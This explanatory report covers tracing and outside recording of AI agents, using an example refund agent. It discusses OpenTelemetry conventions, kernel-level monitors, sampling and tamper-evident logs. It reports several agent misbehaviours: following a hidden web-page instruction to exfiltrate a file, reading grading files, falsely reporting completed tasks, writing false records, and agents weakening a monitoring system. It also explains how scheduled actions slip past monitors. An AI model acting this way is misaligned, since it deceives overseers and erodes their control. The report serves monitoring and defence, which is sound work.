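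When a model provider runs the whole agent loop on its own machines, the customer's instrumentation may record only one long call, so the provider has to supply the spans inside it. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began offering something like this in October 2026. Developers can send traces from the Claude platform, including from agents that Anthropic hosts, to the observability tools they already use. The feature is still in public beta.

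### Weave

Weave, the tracing product from Weights & Biases, displays each agent run as a tree. The company's *Log everything for production monitoring and debugging* describes it as automatically logging inputs, outputs, code and metadata, and totaling time and cost at every level. For the kettle run, an engineer would first see a single line showing totals of 16.0 seconds and $0.0156. Opening it would show the seven steps, and the ten-second refund call would be easy to spot. A chat view shows the same run as a conversation, including the system prompt. If the shop has a feedback button, Weave also stores the customer's rating.

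Unlike costs, the durations of individual steps can't always be added together, because steps can overlap. If the agent had looked up the orders and the refund policy simultaneously, in 0.3 and 0.4 seconds, the two lookups would have delayed the customer by 0.4 seconds, not 0.7. The duration of the parent span is therefore a safer measure of the total delay.

Weights & Biases says that Weave logs "all inputs, outputs, code, and metadata", but it can only do this for code that has instrumentation. Weave also accepts OpenTelemetry traces with "no extra instrumentation required", which helps teams whose applications already produce them and lets teams use Weave with programming languages other than Python and JavaScript. A team whose application has no instrumentation still has to add it.

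### AgentTrace

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a design that puts the model's written reasoning in the same trace as its actions. The AgentTrace Python package sorts events into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers calls to the agent's own functions, the cognitive surface covers prompts, replies and reasoning text, and the contextual surface covers traffic with databases, files and web services.

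A developer passes the agent to a set-up function, which replaces each of the agent's public functions with a wrapper. Whenever the agent calls one of them, the wrapper does the following:

1. It creates a span identifier and either starts a new trace or continues the current one.
2. It writes a "start" event with the function's name and a summary of the inputs.
3. It runs the original function.
4. It searches the result for a marked block of reasoning. If there is one, it logs the block as a cognitive event and returns the answer without it.
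5. It writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the function failed, it writes an "error" event and passes the error on, so the agent reacts as it would have done anyway.

For traffic with outside systems, AgentTrace relies on existing OpenTelemetry code that modifies common web and database libraries while the program runs.

In the kettle run, an engineer might find a line such as "no confirmation, so I will try again" just before the second refund call. With the table alone, the engineer would have to guess why the agent called the tool twice. But a model doesn't always write its reasoning in a marked block, and when it doesn't, there is no such line to log. Wang at TrueFoundry notes that agent spans don't expose a model's private reasoning. Even when a model does write out its reasoning, that reasoning may not be the real cause of its action.

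AgentTrace is best read as a design proposal, because AlSayyad and colleagues report no measurements of its overhead and no test of whether it helped anyone find a fault. They say the overhead is minimal, but they base this on the design, which normally writes two events per call and sends data in batches in the background.

AgentTrace is designed so that a logging failure never stops the agent. If the remote store is unavailable, AgentTrace writes to a file on the local machine, and if that fails too, the agent keeps running without a record. Most software teams would want this, because they don't want a logging fault to take down a website, but a shop whose agent pays out money might prefer the agent to stop when its actions can't be recorded.

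### What OpenTelemetry's conventions contain

Three operations in OpenTelemetry's naming conventions for generative AI cover the whole kettle run. "invoke_agent" is the agent run, "chat" is a model call and "execute_tool" is a tool call. The conventions also include other operations, such as retrieving documents and creating an agent on a remote service.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes agents that run inside the caller's program, as most LangChain agents do, from agents that run on a remote service. From this distinction, an engineer can tell whether the steps inside the agent ran on the team's own machines or someone else's.

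Each attribute has a requirement level. The table lists those that matter most for the refund agent.

| Attribute | Level | In the kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | Required | invoke_agent, chat or execute_tool |
| gen_ai.provider.name | Required for agents and model calls | The company that supplies the model |
| error.type | Required if the step failed | "timeout" on span E |
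| gen_ai.agent.version | Required when available | The version of the refund agent |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | Required when available | Links this run to the customer's later messages |
| gen_ai.request.model | Required when available | The model the shop asked for |
| gen_ai.response.model | Recommended | The model that answered |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens and output_tokens | Recommended | 1,200 and 40 on span B |
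| gen_ai.tool.name | Recommended | The order lookup or the refund tool |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments and result | Opt-in | The order number, the amount and the tool's reply |
| gen_ai.input.messages and output.messages | Opt-in | What the model read and wrote |

The separate attributes for the requested model and the answering model are useful because a provider may answer a request for a general model name with a specific dated version. If the answering model changes on the same day that wrong refunds begin, the traces will show both.

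OpenTelemetry warns that the provider recorded in a trace may differ from the actual one. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a trace might show "openai" for a call to another company's model. The server's address and the model names can help an engineer identify the actual provider.

None of these spans has an attribute for cost. The observability tool calculates it from the token counts and a price list, so a cost of $0.0156 is an estimate until the provider's bill arrives. Providers can cache input text and often charge less for reusing it. The conventions include cached tokens in the input total and also count them separately, so a tool that ignores the separate count will get the cost wrong.

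### Why message content is optional

By default, instrumentation that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions leaves out the instructions, the messages, and the inputs and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry's main reasons are that this text often contains personal information and that there can be a lot of it. Storing it all may cost too much or break privacy rules, and it would let everyone who can look up response times read what customers wrote.

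For the refund agent, this default removes the most useful evidence. Without tool inputs, the trace shows that the refund tool ran for 0.8 seconds and succeeded, but not whether the agent refunded the kettle or the coffee machine.

OpenTelemetry describes two alternatives to leaving message content out. A team can record the content on the spans, which suits testing before release, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, because the team can restrict access to the messages while still letting engineers see the timings. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had not settled on a common format for the reference, so another company's tool might not be able to follow it.

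Products differ in what they store by default. Cloudflare says that Think stores no messages or tool data unless the developer asks for them, whereas Flue stores them unless the developer turns this off. If two teams at the shop each accepted their framework's default, the Think team's records might be useless in a dispute, while the Flue team's might be full of customers' addresses.

### Are the conventions stable yet?

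A convention is stable when its makers promise not to change the names in it. Before that, an update can rename an attribute and break the shop's dashboards and alerts. Published accounts conflict on whether OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI became stable in 2026.

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* and its pages on model calls and agents all had the status "Development". OpenTelemetry promised an updated transition plan before the conventions became stable. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported the same status in May. That month, OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for these conventions, and the old pages now redirect there.

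Shah (2026) wrote in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* on June 22 that the project had released a stable version. But Wang at TrueFoundry wrote that the new repository still had the "Development" label and that there had been no official release as of August 21.

Wang's account is much more convincing because it matches OpenTelemetry's own pages. Shah's sample code still uses the attribute "gen_ai.system", which, according to Greptime, version 1.37 had already replaced with "gen_ai.provider.name". Shah may have mistaken the move to a new repository for a stable release. A team adopting the conventions should therefore record which version it uses and expect some names to change.

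OpenTelemetry's conventions for tracing generative AI have changed often. Greptime lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new format for chat history, a span for retrieving documents and a count of reasoning tokens. An earlier design recorded each message as a separate event, but the project moved away from it because long conversations produced so many events that people struggled to search them.

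### Where traces break

The simplest fault is a step without instrumentation. The missing policy check in the kettle run might have happened without being recorded, and the trace wouldn't show that. Tracing can also stop after an upgrade. In version 7 of the AI SDK, OpenTelemetry support moved into a separate package, and according to Sentry, the SDK produces OpenTelemetry spans only after a developer registers that package. If a team didn't register it, model calls could disappear from the traces while the agent kept working normally. Sentry's guide also tells developers to turn off one of two overlapping tracing systems, because otherwise both could record the same request and inflate the totals.

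Parent links get lost when one program doesn't pass the identifiers on or the next one ignores them. The second program then starts a new trace. If the refund agent had handed the payment to a sub-agent and the link had been lost, the shop would have two unconnected traces, one with the customer's request and the other with the refund. The cost of the first would look too low.

Long content may be cut off because observability tools limit the size of a span. According to OpenTelemetry, even text-only messages can exceed those limits. Suppose an agent reads a customer's 60 orders and refunds the 43rd, but the stored copy ends after the 20th. An engineer who doesn't notice the cut might conclude that the agent made up the order number. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow instrumentation to shorten individual messages while keeping the structure intact, which keeps the record readable but can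 make the cut easier to miss.

Crashes are particularly hard to trace, because tracing software generally sends a span only after the step has ended, and often holds finished spans to send in batches. If the agent's server fails eight seconds into the kettle run, while the refund tool is waiting for an answer, spans B, C and D have ended but may not have left the machine. Spans A and E are still open, so neither gets sent. At best, the shop has three spans whose parent is missing, and no record that the refund call began. A "start" event like AgentTrace's would help if it reached the disk before the crash.

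Inconsistent naming causes less dramatic problems, but probably more of them. OpenTelemetry calls a model call "chat", while the span tree in Sentry's guide labels it "gen_ai.request", so a search for one would miss the other. Anhaia's *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026* describes a dashboard that filters on "gen_ai.request.model" and misses 40% of the spans because one library writes "llm.model_name" instead. The figure seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement, but a filter on one name does miss spans that use another. Under OpenTelemetry's own transition plan, instrumentation built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the old names until a user switches to the new ones, so two applications can both follow the plan and still use different names.

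A team can translate the names before storing the spans. Many teams send their telemetry through the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that sits between the application and the observability tool. Datadog (2026) reports that the Collector became able to standardise generative-AI telemetry in May 2026, and Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) covers how to set this up and remove sensitive content in the Collector. The Collector can translate only the names listed in its configuration, so the team needs to check that list whenever a framework or library changes.

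## How actions are recorded from outside the agent

A trace records which tools an agent called and what they returned, but not everything that happened afterwards. The trace of the kettle run shows a refund attempt that timed out, followed by one that succeeded. If the payment processor had also carried out the first attempt but its reply was lost, the processor's ledger would show two refunds for the same kettle.

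To find the extra refund, the shop needs a record that doesn't come from the agent's own code. It could check the ledger, its system of record for payments. It could also use boundary recording, which captures actions from outside the agent's code, at a gateway, on the network or in the operating system.

### How a timeout becomes a double refund

A timeout means only that no answer came in time. The payment processor may never have received the request, may have paid but lost the reply, or may still be working on it, and the agent can't tell which. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents handle this in 25,930 runs with nine recent models and six simulated services. Li compared the agents' reports with a ledger of what the services had done.

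When the service had finished the job and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again, which the agent in the kettle run did not do. But when the original request was still in progress, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, often because they checked too early, found nothing and tried again. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

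Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem unless the service guarantees a maximum delay. The first refund might never go through, or it might go through an hour later. Until the hour is up, every check returns the same result in both cases, so an agent that gives up waiting and retries in the first case will also retry in the second, and the customer will get two refunds.

The usual remedy for duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and repeats if it retries. The service carries out at most one request per key. When Li let every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. This depends on the agent reusing the same key, and *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that small changes in wording can affect whether it does. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when a second key was described as a "Candidate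 recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was called an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

Li's simulated refund tool ignores repeated requests even without a key. The shop's double refund assumes a less forgiving tool.

### Four places to record from

| Vantage point | What it records | What it misses | In the kettle run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway, a server between the agent and its tools | Each tool call with its inputs and result | Calls that bypass the gateway, and whatever the tool does after its reply is lost | Two refund requests for the same order, one unanswered |
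| Network log | Addresses contacted, times and amounts of data | The content of encrypted traffic, and actions that stay on one machine | Traffic to the payment processor, without the order or amount |
| Operating-system events | Programs started, files opened and connections made | Purpose, and anything on another machine | Which program contacted the processor, and when |
| System of record | Changes that took effect | Failed attempts, and the steps that led to a change | Two refunds |

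A gateway suits the refund agent well because the agent has only three tools, and the shop can route all of them through one server. It suits a coding agent less well, because an agent that can run any command on a machine can also bypass the gateway and contact a service directly.

A network log covers more programs, but often can't show what they are doing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested ways of finding unapproved agents on company computers, using 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads. Rules based on behaviour missed one agent because it ran its model locally and so made no encrypted connection to an outside provider. They also missed an agent that controlled a browser instead of a command line. A detector that identified the remote service did better, but couldn't recognise an agent that reached its model through an undeclared relay.

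Operating-system events give much finer detail. In *AgentSpy* (2026), Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues describe a coding agent that had to find made-up references in a bibliography. The agent's own log recorded running a short piece of code as a single action, but the operating-system record shows that this code connected to Crossref, a database of publications, 35 times to look up seven titles. Later the agent ran a search script that failed, and the system record shows that the script never contacted any website.

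### How AgentSight joins words and actions

System events alone lack context. A program opening a file looks much the same whether the request came from a user or a malicious web page. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) presents an open-source tool that tries to supply this context by recording the messages between the agent and its model at the same time.

AgentSight relies on eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary programs have to ask the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, and each such request is a system call. With eBPF, an administrator can load a program that runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a system call, and the agent's developers don't have to change their code. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) explains that the kernel first analyses the program and rejects it unless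 it can establish, among other things, that the program's flow is bounded and its memory accesses are valid.

AgentSight collects two streams of data:

- Model traffic. The agent encrypts its messages to the model provider, so a network log can't show their content. AgentSight attaches to the functions in the encryption library that send and receive data, and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption.
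- System events. AgentSight records when the agent, or any program descended from it, starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection. It filters out unrelated programs inside the kernel, which keeps the volume manageable.

It then has to work out which model reply led to which event. Suppose the model replies with a command to open a file called refunds.csv. AgentSight looks for three clues:

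- Process ancestry. The program that opened the file should be the agent itself or a descendant of it.
- Timing. The event should follow soon after the model's reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching arguments. The name "refunds.csv" should appear in both the reply and the system call.

Finally, a second language model reads the combined record and writes an assessment of anything suspicious.

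The three clues make a causal link likely, which is far more than either stream shows alone. Zheng and colleagues' claim that the clues "definitively establish" cause and effect is too strong, because if two sub-agents open the same file within half a second of each other, all three clues may fit both.

### What AgentSight costs and what it found

Zheng and colleagues timed a coding agent on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later timed AgentSight and their own tool on three similar tasks, five times each. The table shows how much longer the tasks took with each tool running.

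| Task | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's paper reports an overhead of "less than 3%". The average across its three tasks was 2.9%, but two of them were above 3%. These figures are imprecise because there were so few runs and an agent may take a different number of steps each time. Still, both teams found a slowdown below 5% on every task, which most users probably wouldn't notice.

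The evidence that AgentSight finds problems comes from three case studies. In one, a coding agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model classified this as an attack with high confidence. In another, a research agent kept repeating a search with the same faulty inputs, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked together, and the 3,153 events left after merging showed agents waiting for one another and retrying because they needed the same files.

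These cases show that the method can work, but they don't establish a detection rate. Measuring one would have required testing AgentSight on labelled runs, some known to contain a problem and others known to be harmless, and counting its misses and false alarms.

### Actions that outlast the agent run

AgentSight can miss actions that an agent schedules for later. For example, an agent might write a script, schedule it to run every hour, and then finish its task. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so the script isn't a descendant of the agent, and it runs far more than half a second after the model's reply. Bao and colleagues point out that AgentSight's filter would discard these events before the matching step.

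The tool AgentLoupe tracks an agent's actions by attaching labels inside the kernel. When the agent sends a prompt to its model, AgentLoupe labels that exchange with a number. The number passes to any program the agent then starts, any file that program writes, and any program that later opens the file. An investigator who finds a scheduled script running can follow the number back to the original exchange.

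Labels can spread too far. If a labelled program writes to a file that many other programs read, almost everything soon has the same label. AgentLoupe limits this by assigning a new number to each independent prompt and keeping only a pointer to the old one. In two case studies it traced delayed actions to their source, but Bao and colleagues say they haven't measured how often it links unrelated events or misses real links.

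Agent-Warden also follows files from one program to another, but it doesn't read the model traffic. Cui and colleagues ran one scripted scenario 30 times for each combination of two tool versions and two processor types, and the tool reconstructed the whole chain every time. The scenario had a known answer, so this mostly shows that the tool follows its own rules reliably. Agent-Warden doesn't yet cover some less common ways of reading and writing files, and its labels disappear when the machine restarts.

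### Stronger tests in 2026

In September 2026, King, Zhang and colleagues provided the labelled test that AgentSight lacked in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They collected 4,047 sessions of an agent at work, many of them with planted attacks. Each session ran in its own container, an isolated environment, so it was clear which system calls belonged to which session. For every session, they kept the system calls and the application records, which consisted of the user's prompt, the list of tools and the transcript.

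They then trained or prompted ten detectors to distinguish attacks from harmless sessions, using the application records, the system calls or both. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless session. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the detectors' average AUROC for four of the twelve kinds of attack.

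| Kind of attack | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planting misleading references in retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Injecting commands for the agent to run | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |

The secret copying never appeared in the transcript, so detectors that used only the application records did little better than guessing. The misleading references changed the text that the agent read but barely changed its system calls. Detectors that used both application and system-call records did best, or within 0.006 of the best, on all twelve kinds of attack.

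A harder test used a whole family of attacks that the detectors had not seen in training. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both records, but the highest score, 0.922, came from a small language model that read only the system calls. The default rules of Falco, a widely used security monitor designed for servers, scored 0.572, which suggests that a company can't use its existing monitor on an agent without changes.

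These scores may not carry over to other agents. When King and colleagues switched to a different model and agent program, one detector's score fell to 0.662. The detector relied on the number of temporary files, which the original program created in every session and the new one often didn't.

Bühler and colleagues used system events to look for problems in runs that appeared successful. They gave coding agents 77 tasks, three times each, and looked at the tasks on which all three runs passed the tests. In 18% of these cases the agent did something unrelated to the task, and in 7% it read the files used for grading. In 17% it reached the result without using the guidance developers had supplied.

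AgentSpy distinguishes between prohibitions and obligations, which need different kinds of check. A rule such as "never read a private key" can raise an alert after a single system call, but a rule such as "consult the refund policy" can't, because the agent might still consult it later in the run. AgentSpy's rules for prohibitions caught four of five categories of attack, with no false alarms in 50 runs. However, the researchers ran the agents in isolated test environments, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence of how the rules would perform on a busy production server.

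### How often systems join inside and outside records

The combination that worked best in King and colleagues' tests is rare in published systems. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a November 2026 survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues, reviews 90 studies of agent logs, 16 of which propose ways to record them. Those 16 cover local steps well, such as individual model and tool calls. They record links between agents less consistently, because logging what happened at each end of a handover isn't enough to show who passed what to whom. The logs also include reasoning and permissions less often than inputs, outputs and timings.

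Most of the 16 systems record from inside the agent's software. The survey lists four that record at an outside boundary, and only two that combine information from inside and outside. AgentSight isn't one of the two, presumably because it collects both its streams from outside.

The survey excludes industrial documentation and papers that only introduce a tool, so its findings may not apply to commercial products. Its paper collection also ended in August 2026, before AgentLoupe and AgentSpy appeared.

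### Checking the trace against the ledger

None of the tools that watch the shop's own machines can show what the payment processor did after receiving the request. For that, the shop has to compare its traces with the processor's ledger. It could do so every night:

1. Collect all refund calls from the traces, with the order number, amount and time. This works only if the shop has turned on the recording of tool inputs.
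2. Download the refunds from the processor.
3. Pair each successful call with a refund for the same order and amount.
4. Investigate anything left over.

In the kettle run, the successful call would match one refund but not the other, and an engineer looking into the second refund would then find the call that timed out. The comparison can also reveal a call that returned success although no money moved. If staff also issue refunds by hand, the agent should have its own account with the processor or attach its trace identifier to each refund, so that nobody mistakes a colleague's refund for an agent's error.

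The check shouldn't run only once, soon after the call. In one of Li's tests, requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to go through. Even when the software waited an hour before checking and allowing a retry, 16% of runs ended with a duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore proposes checks that return true, false or unknown. If the result is unknown, the software should check again later, which is safe because the check only reads data.

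Some systems can make the comparison before a change becomes permanent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The application has approved only that change, but a database rule also adds a notification, and the database call still returns success. Their system, EffectMatch, holds the changes back, compares them with the approved list, finds the extra notification and cancels both changes. In tests on 12 business tasks with planted faults, it rejected every mismatch and let every clean run through.

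EffectMatch takes the list of approved changes from the application and the list of actual changes from the database. If the agent supplied either list, the check would rely on the agent's own account of its work. When the system can't establish that it has observed every relevant change, it marks the outcome as indeterminate and stops the workflow from continuing automatically. That may be the best it can do with a payment at another company, because it can't hold the payment back for inspection.

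Agents can use such checks to correct their own reports. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared 144 matched pairs of runs, in which one run included a check of the actual state after the action and the other did not. Checking improved the pooled score for final claims by 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). All of the gain came from the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The GPT model did not improve, because it already reported uncertain results cautiously.

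### What outside records can't settle

If the agent refunds the coffee machine instead of the kettle, the nightly comparison will not catch the error, because the trace and the ledger both show a refund for the coffee machine. A test can catch it because someone has written down the right answer in advance, but a live shop has no such answer for each new customer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) checks 507 business cases by comparing the final database with an expected one to find wrong items, ineligible refunds and duplicate records.

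The ledger also doesn't show whether the agent had permission. The shop would need a record of who approved the refund, under which policy, and whether the approval still applied when the money moved. Zhang and colleagues describe a payment that someone approves shortly before the company blocks the supplier. The block invalidates the approval but doesn't change how the payment request looks.

An agent's purpose is even harder to determine from outside. Bao and colleagues observe that adding a job to a machine's schedule can be harmless or malicious depending on the request behind it. AgentSight and AgentLoupe can show that request and the model's reply, which is often enough to tell whether the agent did what the user wanted. Explaining why the model chose a particular action is a separate problem, and investigators who rely on the model's reasoning text to do so face further difficulties.

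Outside recording also depends on who controls the machine. The shop can load eBPF programs on its own server but not on the payment processor's, and if a model provider hosts the whole agent, the shop has no kernel to observe. King and colleagues also leave several setups on a company's own computers for future work, including agents built into desktop applications and agents already running when the recorder started. Both AgentSpy and Agent-Warden depend on a trustworthy operating system, so anyone who relies on their records also has to protect the machine and the stored logs from tampering.

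## How the record is kept complete, trustworthy and private

When a customer complains about the refunded coffee machine, the shop may not have the trace of that run. To save money, it may never have stored the trace, or may have deleted it after 30 days. If the trace still exists, somebody may have altered it, or a privacy filter may have removed the order number.

### Why operators keep only some traces

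Agent traces can take up a lot of space because each model call contains the whole conversation so far. The kettle run used 6,600 tokens over four model calls, which is roughly 26 kilobytes of text at about four characters per token. Fifty thousand such runs a day would produce about 1.3 gigabytes daily, or 240 gigabytes in six months, which is cheap to store. But a coding agent might make 200 model calls in one run, averaging 50,000 tokens each. That comes to 40 megabytes per run, or 2 terabytes a day for the same number of runs.

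Much of this text is repeated. The last model call in the kettle run had 1,800 input tokens and 140 output tokens, which together contain the entire conversation. If the shop stored each message only once, it would need about 70% less space.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at workshops held by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also described comprehensive monitoring as expensive and mentioned long agent tasks in particular. The usual way to save money is sampling, which means keeping some traces and discarding the rest. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a busy system can often keep 1% of its traces or fewer and still represent the other 99% very accurately. That is enough to measure how long a typical request takes, but a shop that needs the trace of one particular refund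 may find that it was discarded.

OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces per second, and perhaps avoiding it at tens of small traces per second or fewer. The shop's 50,000 runs a day amount to about 0.6 per second. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends not sampling model and agent calls, and the shop should probably follow that advice. The coding agent also produces about 0.6 traces per second, but its traces are large, so its operator may want to discard some.

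### Choosing at the start or after the end

With head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace. Honeycomb explains that OpenTelemetry never creates spans for the runs it doesn't select. This is partly why head sampling adds little overhead, but it also means those spans can't be recovered later.

The software usually bases the decision on the trace identifier, which works as a random number. To keep one run in ten, for example, it could select every identifier that ends in 0. All the servers in a run receive the same identifier, so they reach the same decision. If two servers each chose 10% of runs independently, only 1% of runs would have a complete trace, and another 18% would have half of one. To prevent this, OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends that each step follow the decision made for the step that started it.

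With tail sampling, the software collects all the spans and decides after the run has ended whether to keep the trace. It can apply rules such as "keep every trace that contains an error".

Suppose the refund agent runs 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those runs include a refund. In 200 of those 2,000, the refund tool times out and the trace shows an error. In another 100, the agent refunds the wrong item, but every step succeeds. The table shows roughly how many traces the shop would keep under three policies.

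| Policy | Traces kept | Timeouts kept | Wrong refunds kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling: a random 5% | 500 | 10 of 200 | 5 of 100 |
| Tail sampling: all errors, and 5% of the rest | 690 | 200 of 200 | 5 of 100 |
| Tail sampling: all refunds, and 5% of the rest | 2,400 | 200 of 200 | 100 of 100 |

The rule about errors saves all the timeouts, provided it checks every step and not just the root span. It is no better than head sampling at keeping the wrong refunds, because their traces show no errors. Keeping every run with a refund saves those too, but takes nearly five times the storage of head sampling. For an agent that pays out money, this seems worth the extra storage.

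It also keeps the nightly comparison with the payment processor's ledger useful. If the shop used head sampling at 5%, about 95% of legitimate refunds would have no trace, so a missing trace would no longer be a warning sign.

Tail sampling can make failures look more common than they are. Under the rule about errors, 200 of the 690 stored traces (29%) contain an error, although the true rate is 2%. Each of the other 490 traces stands for 20 runs. The shop can correct for this only if it records how likely each trace was to be kept.

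Tail sampling can also lose failures that head sampling would have kept. A sampler often has no way to detect that a run has ended, so it may wait for a fixed time before deciding whether to keep the trace. If it waits 30 seconds and a 20-minute run fails near the end, it may already have discarded the first part of the trace because no error had appeared. A crash causes a similar problem, because the failed step may never send its span. Head sampling would have kept whatever spans arrived from a selected run, whenever they arrived.

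OpenTelemetry warns that tail sampling can require dozens or hundreds of machines, and that an overloaded sampler may have to fall back on simpler methods. If a faulty release makes the refund agent retry everything, the extra traffic could overload the sampler when the shop most needs its traces.

Instead of discarding the unselected traces, the shop could send them to cheaper storage, an option OpenTelemetry mentions. It could also keep a short record of every run, with the agent's version and each tool call's inputs and result, and save the full conversation only for selected runs. The short record would show which item the agent refunded, though probably not why.

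### How long to keep the record

A team that stores every trace still has to decide when to delete them, and some problems come to light slowly. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists three delays at AI companies in 2026. One false report by a model went undetected for 72 days, one company notified a victim 84 days after a breach, and another company took about four months to confirm a breach. A system that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the original evidence in all three cases. The article is an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, but its argument for keeping logs longer doesn't depend on buying Mitiga's products.

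Different records also need matching retention periods. If the shop keeps traces for 90 days but its tool gateway deletes logs after 14, an engineer investigating a month-old refund will have the agent's trace but no gateway logs to check it against. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across many systems as a barrier to monitoring, and different deletion dates make those logs harder to piece together.

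### Who can write to the log

A log is weak evidence if the program it describes can rewrite it. The refund agent's software needs permission to add entries, but not to edit or delete them. Separating these permissions may be difficult if the log is an ordinary file on the agent's machine.

Log entries are safer if they are sent promptly to a separate account with its own passwords and administrators, because someone who takes over the agent's account can't then automatically change the log. The separation is much weaker if the same engineer administers both accounts, or if the agent can find the log account's password.

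Append-only storage adds another protection by preventing existing entries from being changed or deleted until a set date. However, a program with write permission can still add false entries, and some entries may never arrive. The agent's software can number entries in sequence, so that a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry is missing. A separate check can raise an alert if the agent is running but no telemetry has arrived for several minutes.

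The monitoring software and its settings need protection too. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI reported on October 20, 2026 that two of its agents had weakened monitoring during internal coding work. A company can reduce this risk by denying agents access to the monitor's settings and requiring a person to approve any change to them.

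When another company hosts the agent, that company may hold the full transcript. As the TechRadar article points out, the customer still has the logs of its own databases and login system, which the agent didn't write.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry gets a fingerprint, or hash, computed from its contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the fingerprints that depend on it.

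A toy version, simple enough to work out by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint. The chain starts from 00.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found 2 orders | 3 × 0 + 2 = 2 | 02 |
| 2 | Refunded $250 | 3 × 2 + 250 = 256 | 56 |
| 3 | Sent 1 message | 3 × 56 + 1 = 169 | 69 |

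Suppose an employee wants to hide the coffee machine's refund and changes $250 to $40, the price of the kettle. The second calculation becomes 3 × 2 + 40 = 46, which doesn't match the stored 56. The employee could replace 56 with 46, but then the third calculation becomes 3 × 46 + 1 = 139, which gives 39 instead of 69, so the employee would have to replace that fingerprint too.

If the employee can rewrite the whole log, the new chain will look consistent, so the shop needs a copy of the latest fingerprint where the employee can't change it. For example, it could send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every night. The auditor would have 69 on file, but the altered log's last fingerprint would be 39, and the mismatch would reveal the change.

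It is easy to change an entry without changing its toy fingerprint. A refund of $150 also produces 56, because only the last two digits count. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit fingerprint from the full text of an entry, including its time. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

An investigator with a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint can check whether anyone has since changed, removed or reordered the entries it covers. The copy can't reveal tampering with entries added later. For example, if the shop sends a fingerprint at midnight and someone deletes the entries from 11 a.m. to noon the next day, the midnight fingerprint won't reveal the deletion.

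A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when written. If the agent's software logs "refund failed" after a timeout and the payment processor issues the refund anyway, the chain preserves the mistake. Records can also be deliberately false. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found small-scale false records in roughly 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated after the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Checking for either problem requires a separate record, such as the payment ledger.

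### What ends up in the prompts

Full message content shows which item the agent refunded, and investigators can't know in advance which other details will matter.

Customers may type private information into a chat box, such as an address, a phone number, or a password they think the agent needs to find their account. Tools can add more. An order lookup may return a customer's whole purchase history, and a coding agent may open a settings file that contains the keys to a company's database.

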